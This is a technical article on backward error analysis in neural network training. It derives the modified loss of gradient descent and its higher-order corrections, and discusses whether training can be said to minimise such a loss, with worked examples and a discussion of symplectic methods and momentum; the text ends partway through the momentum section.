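# Modified losses for finite-step training and the test of best prediction

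## Gradient descent, gradient flow and the question of what training minimises

Backward error analysis is a method from numerical analysis for studying the errors a computer makes when it solves a differential equation in finite steps. Each step introduces a small error, and the usual approach is to estimate how far the computed solution is from the true one. Backward error analysis instead looks for a different differential equation that the computed points solve exactly, as the Utrecht University lecture notes *Backward Error Analysis* describe it.

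*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) brought the method to the study of neural networks. It treated training as a computation of this kind and derived an equation that the training steps follow more closely than they follow gradient flow on the original loss. This equation is gradient flow on a different function, which the paper called the modified loss. Barrett and Dherin, and others since, have described training as minimising the modified loss. That description moves from a fact about the path a network's parameters take to a claim about the goal of training, and judging whether that step is justified takes some background.

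### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. θ denotes all the parameters together, as a single point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The loss L takes θ and returns one number, usually the network's average error over a set of training examples, and smaller is better. L always means the *stated* loss, the function whose gradient the training code computes.

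The gradient g is the vector of L's slopes at θ, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which L rises fastest. The Hessian H is the matrix of L's second derivatives at θ, and a small move d in the parameters changes g by about Hd. Each eigenvalue λ of H is the curvature of L along one direction, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

Gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, repeats one line:

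θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − h·g(θₙ)

Here h is the step size, which practitioners usually call the learning rate. Calculating g over every example takes a lot of computation, so most training uses mini-batches, where each step takes the gradient of the average loss on a different small subset of the examples. The path then depends on which subsets are chosen and in what order. For now, gradient descent means the full-batch version, which uses all the examples at every step.

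The stability of gradient descent depends on the sharpness and the step size h. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the parabola Sx²/2, whose sharpness is S everywhere. One step turns x into (1 − hS)x. If S is larger than 2/h, the factor 1 − hS is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. When neural networks are trained, their sharpness tends to rise to this threshold and stay there, which researchers call the edge of stability.

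### The smooth path and the steps

Gradient flow is the continuous counterpart of gradient descent. The point θ moves without pause, and its velocity at every moment is minus the gradient:

dθ/dt = −g(θ)

Along this path, L falls at a rate equal to the squared length of g, so it never rises. In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) recall the theorem that exactly one such path leaves each starting point, as long as the gradient does not change infinitely fast anywhere.

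Few flows have a formula for their solution, so people approximate them. The oldest way is Euler's method, which repeatedly takes the velocity at the current point and moves at that velocity for a short time h. Gradient flow has velocity −g(θ), so each Euler step changes θ by −h·g(θ), which is the gradient descent update. Step n of gradient descent therefore corresponds to time nh on the flow. Elkabetz and Cohen use the match between the two methods to apply a century of theory about Euler's method to training.

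The loss L = θ²/2, with a single parameter θ, has gradient θ and sharpness 1. A step size of h = 0.5 is far below the threshold of 2, above which gradient descent diverges. Starting from θ = 1, each step of gradient descent with this h halves θ, while gradient flow has the solution θ(t) = e⁻ᵗ.

| Step | Time | Gradient descent | Gradient flow on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
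| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.223 |

The training code contains θ²/2 and nothing else, yet the flow of θ²/2 misses every point after the start. Gradient descent gets ahead because it commits to the slope at the beginning of the step, whereas the flow slows down as the slope becomes gentler. A Taylor expansion gives the size of the gap, and *Learning the identity* (2026), a study of how training selects among possible solutions, sets it out compactly. After time h the flow stands at

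θ − hg + (h²/2)Hg + terms of order h³

and gradient descent stands at θ − hg. The leading discrepancy is therefore (h²/2)Hg. In the example H and g are both 1, which gives 0.125. The true gap after one step is 0.107, and the higher-order terms account for the difference.

Elkabetz and Cohen proved a bound on how far the steps can stray from the flow over a whole training run, and it depends mostly on the smallest eigenvalue of H along the path. Errors die out where the loss curves upward in every direction, but they can compound where it curves downward in some direction. In the worst case, h has to shrink exponentially with the length of the run to keep the steps close to the flow. Elkabetz and Cohen then showed that certain deep networks which start near zero are much better behaved than this, and in their experiments with simple networks a smaller step size often changed the path only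 slightly. Larger steps are a greater concern, because Cohen and colleagues find that most of the discrepancy between gradient descent and gradient flow arises at the edge of stability, where practical training tends to operate.

### A loss with a whole curve of minima

On the parabola the mismatch does no lasting harm, because the steps and the flow both end at θ = 0. Things are different when a loss has many minima. Barrett and Dherin studied about the smallest example there is, a network with two parameters a and b that turns an input x into the output abx. They trained it on one example with target y, so the loss is (y − abx)²/2. Setting x = y = 1 leaves

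L(a,b) = (1 − ab)²/2

This loss is zero wherever ab = 1, a hyperbola through points such as (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼). All these points are minima of L, but they differ in sharpness. At any point on the curve, H has eigenvalue 0 in the direction along the curve and a² + b² in the direction across it, so the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½).

Gradient flow and gradient descent can reach different minima from the same starting point. Let r = 1 − ab be the remaining error. Gradient flow changes a at the rate br and b at the rate ar, so a² − b² changes at the rate 2abr − 2bar = 0, and the flow preserves the initial imbalance between a and b. One step of gradient descent replaces a by a + hbr and b by b + har, which multiplies a² − b² by 1 − h²r². For moderate h, the imbalance shrinks a little at every step until the error is gone.

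From the starting point (2, 1), gradient flow arrives at about (1.817, 0.550), where the sharpness is 3.61. Gradient descent with h = 0.2 arrives at about (1.787, 0.560), where the sharpness is 3.51. Both drive L to zero but end at different networks. The difference is small here because the error r vanishes within a few steps. In Barrett and Dherin's runs, larger step sizes also led to minima with a smaller a² + b².

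Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* that the equation of gradient flow on L does not contain the step size h, so it cannot account for any behaviour that depends on h. One example is which minimum on the hyperbola gradient descent reaches.

### From a better prediction to a hidden objective

Barrett and Dherin kept gradient flow but changed the loss. Their modified loss, L + (h/4)‖g‖², adds a small penalty on the squared length of the gradient g. They proved that after one step, the flow on this loss differs from gradient descent by order h³, compared with order h² for the flow on L. For the parabola with h = 0.5, the modified loss is 0.625θ². After one and two steps its flow reaches 0.535 and 0.287, which is much closer to gradient descent's 0.5 and 0.25 than the 0.607 and 0.368 reached by the flow on the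 original loss.

The result so far is about prediction, but Barrett and Dherin go further in their discussion, describing gradient descent as an algorithm that "effectively optimizes a modified loss". Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, write down the same corrected flow and infer from it that "GD can thus be seen as implicitly minimising the modified loss". Applied work also describes training this way. Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, study networks that learn from graphs and are often trained on sampled pieces of the graph to save memory. They ask what objective such training optimises, derive a modified loss for each way of sampling, and conclude that different samplers solve different learning problems.

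The "thus" presumably rests on the following argument. Gradient flow on a function F lowers F at every moment until it comes to rest, so it is natural to say that the flow minimises F. Gradient descent on L stays close to gradient flow on the modified loss, so it comes close to minimising the modified loss. This minimisation is implicit because the modified loss does not appear in the code.

The premises are sound for small h, but the conclusion is less clear, because "minimise" can refer to the destination or to the path taken to reach it. Barrett and Dherin note that L and the modified loss have the same global minima, because the penalty is never negative and is zero wherever the gradient is zero. On the two-parameter loss, both functions are lowest exactly on the curve ab = 1, so they agree on which parameter values are best. The modified loss describes the path more accurately, and therefore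 also which point on the curve the path leads to. Calling it the real objective assumes that the path is what identifies an objective.

### The predictive-fit criterion

That decision can be stated as a general rule: the objective of training is whatever function best predicts the path of the parameters. We call this the predictive-fit criterion. To apply it, we record the parameters θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … from an actual run. For each candidate function F, we run gradient flow on F from θ₀ and sum the squared distances between its positions at times h, 2h, 3h, … and the corresponding recorded parameters. The criterion selects the candidate with the smallest total. Over the first two steps of the parabola example, the total is about 0.025 for L and about 0.0026 for the modified loss, so the criterion selects the modified loss.

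The criterion can rank functions only after we choose an update rule, which turns a function into a predicted path. The comparison here used gradient flow. If it had used gradient descent with h = 0.5, L would have scored exactly zero, because applying that rule to L generated the record.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, come closest to using the criterion as a working method. They look for a regulariser, an extra term in the loss, by fitting its gradient to the gap between the parameter updates of a real run and the gradient of the stated loss. As a check, they tried to recover Barrett and Dherin's penalty from data. For full-batch gradient descent the gap is zero by construction, because every update is −h times the gradient, so for this test they compared the updates with the gradient flow path of L instead. They report that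 the method can recover the penalty that theory predicts.

Even with the rule fixed, more than one function may meet the criterion. Rosca and Deisenroth remark that many different flows match a gradient descent step to the same order in h if the correction may depend on where the step began. Rudoler and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked only at the end of training. They fitted a linear regression with ten coefficients and stopped it early. Theory predicts that the result equals the minimum of a penalised loss, with the penalty set by a ten-by-ten matrix. That matrix has 55 free entries, but one finished run gives only ten equations, so they fitted a diagonal matrix, which has ten. It differed from the theoretical matrix, yet retraining with it as an explicit penalty and no early stopping gave the same weights. Runs on ten separate datasets were enough to recover the full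 matrix. An endpoint is much weaker evidence than a whole path, but it is not yet known how far a whole path would reduce the number of possible functions.

The other open question is how much simplicity should count. Rudoler and colleagues also tried to describe dropout, a technique that switches off random units of the network during training, by a penalty on the squared size of the weights with a single adjustable number. This penalty accounted for only a small part of the gradient it was supposed to explain, and networks retrained with it did not match the test performance of the originals. A more elaborate penalty would fit better, but a function with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any record, including its chance features. The modified loss for gradient descent raises the same difficulty in a milder form, because further corrections in higher powers of h can improve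 the fit at small step sizes but make the function longer. L is the shortest candidate, since it is already in the code. Best prediction alone gives no reason to stop at any particular length, so whoever applies the criterion has to decide how much accuracy an extra term must add to be worth including.

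## How the corrected loss is built, one power of the step size at a time

Every candidate longer than L comes out of the same calculation, which begins with an unknown velocity:

dθ/dt = −g + h·f₁ + h²·f₂ + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are vectors that depend on the position θ but not on h. We want to choose them so that following this flow from θ for time h ends at θ − hg, the point that one step of gradient descent reaches.

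### Matching one step

Call the whole right-hand side v. A Taylor expansion in time gives the position after time h:

θ(h) = θ + h·v + (h²/2)·dv/dt + (h³/6)·d²v/dt² + …

The velocity v changes only because θ moves, so dv/dt is the Jacobian of v (the matrix of its first derivatives) multiplied by v itself. To lowest order in h, v is −g and its Jacobian is −H, which makes dv/dt equal to Hg. Substituting this and collecting powers of h gives

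θ(h) = θ − hg + h²(f₁ + Hg/2) + terms of order h³

The gradient descent step θ − hg has no h² term, so the bracket has to be zero:

f₁ = −Hg/2

The flow on L lags behind gradient descent because its average velocity over the step is about −(g − hHg/2), rather than −g. The extra −hHg/2 in the corrected flow's velocity makes up the difference.

The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so the correction h·f₁ = −(h/2)Hg is minus the gradient of (h/4)‖g‖². Adding the original −g gives gradient flow on L + (h/4)‖g‖², the modified loss of Barrett and Dherin. The quarter is the product of a half from the Taylor expansion and a half that cancels the 2 from differentiating the square. The matching works from any starting point, and f₁ depends only on position, so the same equation applies to every step of the run.

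Gradient flow on the two-parameter loss L = (1 − ab)²/2 leaves the imbalance a² − b² unchanged. On the modified loss, the correction makes the imbalance decay at the rate hr², where r = 1 − ab is the remaining error. Over time h, this multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − h²r², the same factor as for one step of gradient descent.

The match is only approximate once the steps are large. Starting from (2, 1), where the imbalance is 3, gradient descent with h = 0.05 ends with an imbalance of about 2.981 and the modified flow with about 2.985, so the correction accounts for roughly four fifths of the change. With h = 0.2, gradient descent ends at 2.879 and the modified flow at 2.955, so the correction accounts for a little over a third of the change.

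### The second correction

The next correction comes from the h³ terms, which have three sources. The first is f₂ itself. The second is the (h²/2)·dv/dt term, which contributes H²g/2 + ∇³L[g,g]/4 through f₁ = −Hg/2. The third is the (h³/6)·d²v/dt² term, which contributes −(H²g + ∇³L[g,g])/6. Here ∇³L[g,g] is the vector obtained by differentiating H in the direction of g and multiplying the resulting matrix by g. It measures how the curvature changes along the gradient.

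These terms must again add up to zero, which gives

f₂ = −(H²g/3 + ∇³L[g,g]/12)

Rosca and colleagues state this formula for gradient descent, and *Backward Error Analysis* derives the equivalent formula for Euler's method with any velocity. Unlike f₁, f₂ is usually not the gradient of any function, so adding it improves the modified equation but does not necessarily give a better modified loss.

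The equation y′ = y² with y = 1 at the start, an example in the lecture notes, tests both formulas. Here it is gradient flow on L = −θ³/3, with g = −θ², H = −2θ and a third derivative of −2. The formulas give f₁ = −θ³ and f₂ = (3/2)θ⁴, which match the notes. The coefficient 3/2 is the sum of 4/3 from the H²g term and 1/6 from the third-derivative term.

This loss has no minimum, and the flow on L reaches infinity at time 1. Gradient descent also grows, but it is finite after any number of steps. The first correction changes the velocity to θ² − hθ³, which is zero at θ = 1/h, so the corrected flow levels off there and, like gradient descent, stays finite for all time. It is still not very accurate. In the notes' plot for h = 0.1, the corrected solution is not much closer to the Euler steps than the uncorrected one is.

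### What each correction does to the error

Rosca and colleagues give the general rule: with n corrections, the error after one step is of order hⁿ⁺². Adding f₂ therefore takes the error per step from the h³ of the modified loss to h⁴. (An appendix to Barrett and Dherin's paper gives hⁿ⁺¹, which is a weaker bound than their own theorem for the first correction.)

Training lasts for many steps, so the error over a fixed time matters more than the error in one step. Covering a time T takes T/h steps, so if each step adds an error of order hⁿ⁺², the total error is of order hⁿ⁺¹. *Backward Error Analysis* describes Euler's method as a first-order approximation to the original equation and a second-order approximation to the equation corrected by f₁.

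Errors from earlier steps can shrink or grow as training continues. Miyagawa's *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives an exact formula for how the gap between a flow and gradient descent changes from one step to the next. The change is the new error from the current step plus −h times the difference between the gradients at the two positions. When the gap e is small, that difference is about He, where H is the Hessian, so a gap along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ gets multiplied by 1 − hλ. An old error therefore shrinks if λ is between 0 and 2/h and grows if λ is negative, which is why Elkabetz and Cohen's bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue. The corrections reduce the new error at each step but do not remove this multiplication.

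For the loss θ²/2, starting from θ = 1, the solutions have explicit formulas, so the order of each gap in the step size is easy to check. The table gives the gap between gradient descent and each flow at time 1.

| h | Gradient descent | Gap, flow on L | Gap, with f₁ | Gap, with f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1179 | 0.0365 | 0.0136 |
| 0.25 | 0.3164 | 0.0515 | 0.0082 | 0.0016 |
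| 0.125 | 0.3436 | 0.0243 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |

Halving h cuts the gap by a factor of about two for the flow on L, about four with the first correction, and about eight with both. The second correction removes a bit more than half of the gap left after the first at h = 0.5, and about nine tenths of it at h = 0.125.

### The parabola to all orders

For the general parabola L = λθ²/2, the whole series is within reach. The gradient is λθ, the Hessian is λ and the third derivative is zero, so f₁ = −λ²θ/2 and f₂ = −λ³θ/3. The pattern continues, and the velocity is −ρθ with the decay rate

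ρ = λ + hλ²/2 + h²λ³/3 + …

The sum can be found without the series. Gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − hλ at each step, and a flow with velocity −ρθ multiplies it by e^(−ρh) over the same time. The two agree exactly when

ρ = −ln(1 − hλ)/h

Expanding the logarithm in powers of hλ gives back the series, which converges to this value when hλ is positive and below 1.

When hλ = 0.5, the partial sums of hρ are 0.5, 0.625, 0.667 and 0.682, and the exact value is 0.693. The first correction closes about two thirds of the gap, and the first two together close about 86%. If λ = 1 and h = 0.5, these sums are also the coefficients of θ² in the successive modified losses. The gradient flow of the exact modified loss, about 0.693θ², passes through every gradient descent step.

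The series converges much more slowly when hλ is close to 1. At hλ = 0.9 the exact value of hρ is 2.303. The first correction raises the sum from 0.9 to 1.305, and the first ten terms add up to only 2.12. At hλ = 1, gradient descent lands on the minimum in a single step, which would require an infinite decay rate. For larger hλ it lands on the other side of the minimum, and the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number.

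When the curvature is negative, the first correction slows the flow instead of speeding it up. With hλ = −0.5, gradient descent moves away from the maximum at zero, multiplying θ by 1.5 at each step, whereas the flow on L multiplies it by 1.649. The first correction lowers the flow's factor to 1.455, and the second raises it to 1.517. The first correction slows the escape because its penalty is smallest where the gradient is zero, as it is at the maximum.

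A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into one parabola per eigenvector of H, each with its own rate. For a general loss, Rosca and colleagues prove by induction that the n-th correction always contains the term −Hⁿg/(n+1), plus terms with third or higher derivatives of L. The logarithm therefore gives part of the correction for every loss, and all of it when L is quadratic.

Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, the first correction changes the velocity by a fraction hλ/2. This is negligible in most directions of a neural network's loss, which are nearly flat. But in the sharpest direction, training can reach the edge of stability, where hλ is about 2. The first correction is then as large as the gradient itself, and we have no reason to expect a truncated series in powers of hλ to be accurate.

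### Barrett and Dherin's experiments

Barrett and Dherin tested the first correction in 2020, starting with the two-parameter network trained on one example with x = 1 and y = 0.6. They ran gradient descent from (2.8, 3.5) with step sizes of 0.001, 0.025 and 0.18. They also computed gradient flow on the modified loss for h = 0.025, using Euler steps of 0.0001 to keep the numerical error negligible.

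With h = 0.001, gradient descent followed the flow on L. With h = 0.025, it took a longer route to a different minimum, and the modified flow stayed closer to that route than the flow on L did. With h = 0.18, it jumped back and forth across the curve of minima until it happened to land in a region with small gradients, and the corrected equation no longer described it. The sharpness λ explains these results. It is about 29 at the starting point, so hλ is 0.73 for the middle step size and more than 5 for the largest.

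They then added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with a coefficient 40 times as large as the one that h = 0.025 produces implicitly. Training on this loss with very small steps led to minima in the flattest part of the curve, where a² + b² is smallest. Gradient descent on L could not have reached these minima just by using a larger step, because it would have needed h = 1, which would have made it diverge.

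Barrett and Dherin next trained five-layer fully connected networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using six widths from 50 to 1,600 units per layer and seven step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. They kept the networks that classified every training example correctly, and measured the mean squared gradient (‖g‖² divided by the number of parameters m) at the point in training when test accuracy was highest. Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. They also lost less accuracy when Barrett and Dherin added random noise to the trained parameters.

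The pattern could have come from when the measurements were taken, since a run with larger steps moves further in the same number of steps. So Barrett and Dherin repeated the comparison after a fixed number of steps and again after a fixed time nh. In both cases, larger steps went with a smaller mean squared gradient relative to the loss.

Their conclusion about network size is weaker. They report that larger networks also have smaller mean squared gradients, and they give the strength of the implicit penalty as hm/4, which grows with the number of parameters m. But the penalty multiplies this strength by the mean squared gradient, so m cancels and leaves (h/4)‖g‖² for a network of any size. Dividing by m also makes the mean squared gradient smaller for a larger network unless ‖g‖² grows at least in proportion to m. The correlation with test accuracy may be real, but the derivation does not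 predict it.

They also trained a larger model, the 18-layer image classifier ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small colour photographs. Using mini-batches of 512 images and five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.2, they again found smaller gradients and higher test accuracy with larger steps. Adding the penalty explicitly raised test accuracy by more than 12%, which they took as evidence that the implicit penalty helps too.

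Only the two-parameter experiment compares a predicted path with an actual one. The others test whether larger steps go with smaller gradients, as the theory implies, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Most of the network runs also used mini-batches, while the derivation covers only full-batch gradient descent. However, Barrett and Dherin found the same relationship in a set of full-batch runs.

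### How much the correction improves the prediction

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent and h = 0.01. They also ran gradient flow on L and on the modified loss, and tracked how far each flow's parameters were from those of gradient descent.

Early in training, while the sharpness was below 2/h = 200 and gradient descent was stable, the modified loss predicted better than L. Its flow stayed closer to gradient descent in parameter space and gave closer values for the training loss, the squared gradient and the network's outputs on two examples. But the flow on L was already a good approximation, and Cohen and colleagues judged the improvement marginal. Once the sharpness reached 200, both flows moved far from gradient descent. They therefore left the penalty out of their own continuous model, which averages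 over the oscillations, to keep it simple.

Cohen and colleagues' method may understate the value of the correction. They generally ran 10 to 15 steps of the optimiser before starting the flows. The comparison worked better that way, and they suggest that large gradients in those first steps might be a reason. The correction is proportional to Hg, so it may matter most in the steps that the comparison skips. They considered this possibility and expect the effect on the rest of training to be negligible. Rosca and colleagues also compared the flows on neural networks. They too found that the first correction improves on the flow on L, but in their tests a substantial gap remained.

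Cohen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the evidence from explicit penalties. Adding (τ/4)‖g‖² to the loss is supposed to imitate training with a larger step size τ. On a parabola with sharpness S, gradient descent with step size h on this new loss multiplies θ by 1 − hS − hτS²/2 at each step. It becomes unstable when hS + hτS²/2 exceeds 2, which happens at a lower sharpness than 2/h. The penalty therefore moves the edge of stability, in addition to any effect it has on the smooth path.

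They checked this with the same kind of network, using h = 0.01 and τ = 0.04. The formula gives a new sharpness limit of about 78, and in the experiment the sharpness levelled off there instead of at 200. A network trained with an actual step size of 0.04 would have a limit of 2/0.04 = 50, so the explicit penalty did not reproduce the larger step size either. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this lower sharpness limit improves test accuracy in published experiments with explicit penalties, and that an accurate simulation of gradient flow on the modified loss would show no such gain. They have not tested that prediction, but the same confounder could explain the 12% gain on ResNet-18.

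## Why the second correction usually cannot be written as a loss

The first correction, f₁ = −Hg/2, can be written as a modified loss for any L. The second, f₂ = −(H²g/3 + ∇³L[g,g]/12), usually cannot, because this is possible exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric, and for most losses it is not.

### The symmetry test

If a velocity v is minus the gradient of some function F, its Jacobian is minus the Hessian of F. Every Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter, so vᵢ must change with θⱼ at the same rate as vⱼ changes with θᵢ. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric throughout a region without holes, such an F exists there.

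If F is the height on a map, adding up the slope along any closed loop gives zero, because the walk ends at the height where it began. An asymmetric Jacobian makes the total around some small loop nonzero, so no F can have those slopes.

To apply the test to f₂, let T be the derivative of H along g, so that ∇³L[g,g] = Tg. Like H, T is a symmetric matrix. Differentiating the two parts of f₂ gives

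Jacobian of H²g = HT + symmetric terms

Jacobian of Tg = 2TH + symmetric terms

The transpose of HT is TH. Subtracting from the Jacobian of f₂ its own transpose therefore leaves

−(HT − TH)/3 − 2(TH − HT)/12 = −(HT − TH)/6

The velocities −g and f₁ always pass the test, so the corrected flow is a gradient flow at order h² only where HT = TH, that is, where the Hessian commutes with its own change along the gradient. When the eigenvalues of H are all different, this means that moving the parameters along g changes the amounts of curvature but not its directions.

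Choosing a different function does not avoid this. Matching one step from every starting point determines f₁ and f₂ completely, so if the gradient flow of L + hF₁ + h²F₂ has an error of order h⁴ per step, then f₂ must equal −∇F₂.

The two matrices do commute for some families of losses:

- With a single parameter, H and T are numbers. Every continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another, so a modified loss exists at every order. For the earlier example L = −θ³/3, it is −θ³/3 + hθ⁴/4 − 3h²θ⁵/10 up to the second correction.
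- For a quadratic loss, H is constant and T is zero. The h² term of the modified loss is gᵀHg/6. Linear regression with squared error falls in this class.
- A separable loss is a sum of functions of one parameter each, which makes H and T diagonal. Rotating the coordinates of such a loss changes nothing, because gradient descent behaves the same way in rotated coordinates.
- If the loss depends only on the distance from some centre, every correction points along the line through the centre, and a field of that kind is always a gradient.

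Even in one dimension, the h² term is more complicated than (h/4)‖g‖². Its coefficient is L′²L″/12 plus one sixth of the integral of L′L″². That integral cannot be written in terms of the derivatives of L at the current point, so its value can depend on the shape of L between that point and the point where the integration starts.

Neural networks multiply the weights of one layer by those of the next, so their losses generally fall outside all four families. Dropping the third-derivative term and keeping only −H²g/3 leaves a mismatch of −(HT − TH)/3, twice as large as before. Rosca and colleagues acknowledge that the flow they build from the Hessian terms alone is not always the gradient of a real-valued function.

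### The two-parameter loss

The loss L(a,b) = (1 − ab)²/2 is simple enough to check by hand. With r = 1 − ab, its gradient is −r(b, a), and its Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 2ab − 1. Differentiating the Hessian along the gradient gives a matrix T with diagonal entries −2rab and off-diagonal entries −2r(a² + b²).

Because the diagonal entries of T are equal, most of the products in HT − TH cancel. The upper-right entry is 2r(a⁴ − b⁴), the lower-left entry is its negative, and the diagonal is zero. Dividing by six gives the mismatch between the two cross-derivatives of f₂:

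|(1 − ab)(a⁴ − b⁴)|/3

At a = 1 and b = 0 this is 1/3, which matches a direct calculation. At that point, the a-component of f₂ changes with b at the rate 5/3, and the b-component changes with a at the rate 2. If f₂ were a gradient, the two rates would be equal.

The mismatch vanishes only at the minima, where ab = 1, and on the lines where |a| = |b|. Gradient descent that starts on one of these lines stays on it, so the problem there effectively has one parameter. But a modified loss requires symmetry throughout a region, and any region around a minimum or one of these lines contains points where the test fails.

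At (2, 1), the starting point of the earlier comparison, the mismatch in f₂ is 5. It enters the velocity multiplied by h², so with h = 0.2 it contributes 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. The entries of the Hessian at that point are 1, 3 and 4, so by comparison the part of the motion that no loss can describe is modest but not negligible.

Losing the modified loss does not mean that nothing decreases. Since ∇³L[g,g] = Tg, the flow with both corrections is

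dθ/dt = −(I + hH/2 + h²(H²/3 + T/12))g

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets is symmetric, and for small h all its eigenvalues are positive, so the flow still lowers L at every moment. It moves downhill on the stated loss, but it stretches the gradient by a factor that varies with position and direction. Someone who accepts this as the update rule needs no modified loss at all.

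### Where the asymmetry comes from

A single step of gradient descent shows why a smooth flow runs into this problem. The step sends θ to θ − hg, and the Jacobian of that map, I − hH, is symmetric for any function being minimized.

The position that gradient flow reaches after time h usually fails the test because its Jacobian with respect to the starting point is not symmetric. Gradient flow is effectively a long series of very small gradient descent steps, so its Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of those steps. Each of these is symmetric, but a product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute. If the Hessian's eigenvectors change direction along the path, the factors do not commute, and the Jacobian of the whole movement differs from its transpose by (h³/6)(HT − TH) plus higher-order terms.

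A flow that imitates gradient descent must cancel this asymmetry. The first correction cannot do so because its own contribution to the asymmetry is of higher order in h. The second correction, f₂, contributes exactly the required amount, −(h³/6)(HT − TH), over one step. Its non-gradient part therefore allows a smooth flow to match the symmetric Jacobian of a gradient descent step.

### The tree rule

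Higher corrections contain more terms, and differentiating each one by hand soon becomes impractical. Rooted trees organise the calculation. A rooted tree is a set of points joined by lines with no closed loops, with one point marked as the root. Each point stands for a derivative of L, and each line means that the two derivatives it joins are multiplied and summed over a shared coordinate. The root carries one extra, unsummed coordinate, which makes the result a vector. A single point gives g, and two joined points give Hg. Three points in a row give H²g if the root is at an end and ∇³L[g,g] if it is in the middle.

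Hairer (1999), in the University of Geneva lecture notes *Numerical Geometric Integration*, writes the modified equations of a large class of numerical methods in this way, with each method given by a list of numbers, one per tree. For Euler's method every number after the first is zero, and Hairer's formulas then give the same coefficients of f₂, 1/3 and 1/12. Hairer also shows that reversing a method in time changes the sign of its odd-power corrections but not its even-power ones. Implicit Euler, which uses the gradient at the end of the step instead of the beginning, is Euler's method reversed, so its f₁ has the opposite sign, but its f₂ is the same and fails the same test.

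To see when a sum of trees is a gradient, take the root away. A tree without a root has no free coordinate, so it gives a number at each θ, which makes it a function. Three points in a row give gᵀHg. By the product rule, differentiating this function means differentiating each point in turn, and differentiating a point gives it a free coordinate, which is what makes it a root. The gradient of an unrooted tree is therefore the sum of all its rooted versions:

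∇(gᵀHg) = 2H²g + ∇³L[g,g]

The 2 is there because either end can serve as the root. More generally, the symmetry number of a rooted tree counts the ways of rearranging its points that leave the rooted tree unchanged. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) prove in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* that the sum is a gradient for every smooth loss if each rooted tree's coefficient times its symmetry number does not depend on which point is the root.

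Three points in a row have symmetry number 1 when the root is at an end, and 2 when the root is in the middle, because the two outer points can then change places. The adjusted coefficients in f₂ are therefore 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 and 1/12 × 2 = 1/6. Their difference is the same 1/6 that multiplies HT − TH in the symmetry test.

This also explains why the first correction can always be written as a loss. A tree with two points is the same whichever point is the root, so there is only one coefficient, with no other coefficient to match.

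### Modified energies in mechanics

The same analysis gives a better result in mechanics. A Hamiltonian system, such as a planet moving around the sun, has positions q, momenta p and an energy E(p,q). Each position changes at the rate ∂E/∂p and each momentum at the rate −∂E/∂q. The exact motion conserves E and also preserves a geometric quantity. For one position and one momentum, this quantity is the area of any patch of starting states as the motion carries it along. Symplectic integrators are numerical methods whose steps also preserve this geometric quantity.

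Hairer's theorem is that a symplectic method applied to a smooth Hamiltonian system has a modified equation that is Hamiltonian at every order. Each correction comes from its own energy function, so the method has a modified energy to any number of terms. The proof goes one correction at a time. If the corrections so far all come from energies, the flow with those corrections preserves the geometric quantity, and so does the numerical step. Comparing their Jacobians shows that the next correction's Jacobian is symmetric once it is multiplied by the matrix that links positions to momenta. The next correction therefore comes from an energy too, at least in a region without holes.

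The induction works because two symplectic steps in a row make another symplectic step, and the exact motion over any length of time is also symplectic. Two gradient descent steps in a row, however, are not in general a single gradient descent step on any function.

Hairer, in *Backward analysis of numerical integrators and symplectic methods*, proves the result through rooted trees instead. For Hamiltonian systems, moving the root along one line must reverse the sign of the adjusted coefficient, because the matrix that links positions to momenta is antisymmetric. The implicit midpoint rule, a symplectic method that uses the velocity halfway between the start and the end of the step, has adjusted coefficients of 1/12 and −1/12 on the trees with three points, as the theorem requires. For gradient flow, a modified loss would require these two coefficients to be equal, so the midpoint rule has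 no modified loss at that order either.

Hairer's lecture notes show the practical value of a modified energy by simulating two bodies that attract each other, with an orbit of eccentricity 0.6. Euler's method with a step size of 0.0005 spirals outwards over 400,000 steps. Symplectic Euler, which uses the new value of one variable when updating the other, stays close to a slowly turning ellipse even with a step size 100 times larger. The energy error of Euler's method grows linearly with time, while that of symplectic Euler stays bounded. *Geometric Numerical Integration* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2006) treats this as one case of a general pattern in which a method's geometric properties carry over to its modified equation.

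### Momentum as gradient descent on another loss

Gradient descent steps have a symmetric Jacobian, and Cattaneo and Shigida found the same property in heavy-ball momentum, a more complicated training algorithm. Besides the parameters θ, heavy-ball momentum keeps a vector w. Each step replaces w by βw − g(θ) and then θ by θ + hw, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the influence of old gradients fades. When the gradient g is constant, w settles at −g/(1−β), so the parameters move as they would under gradient descent with step size η = h/(1−β).

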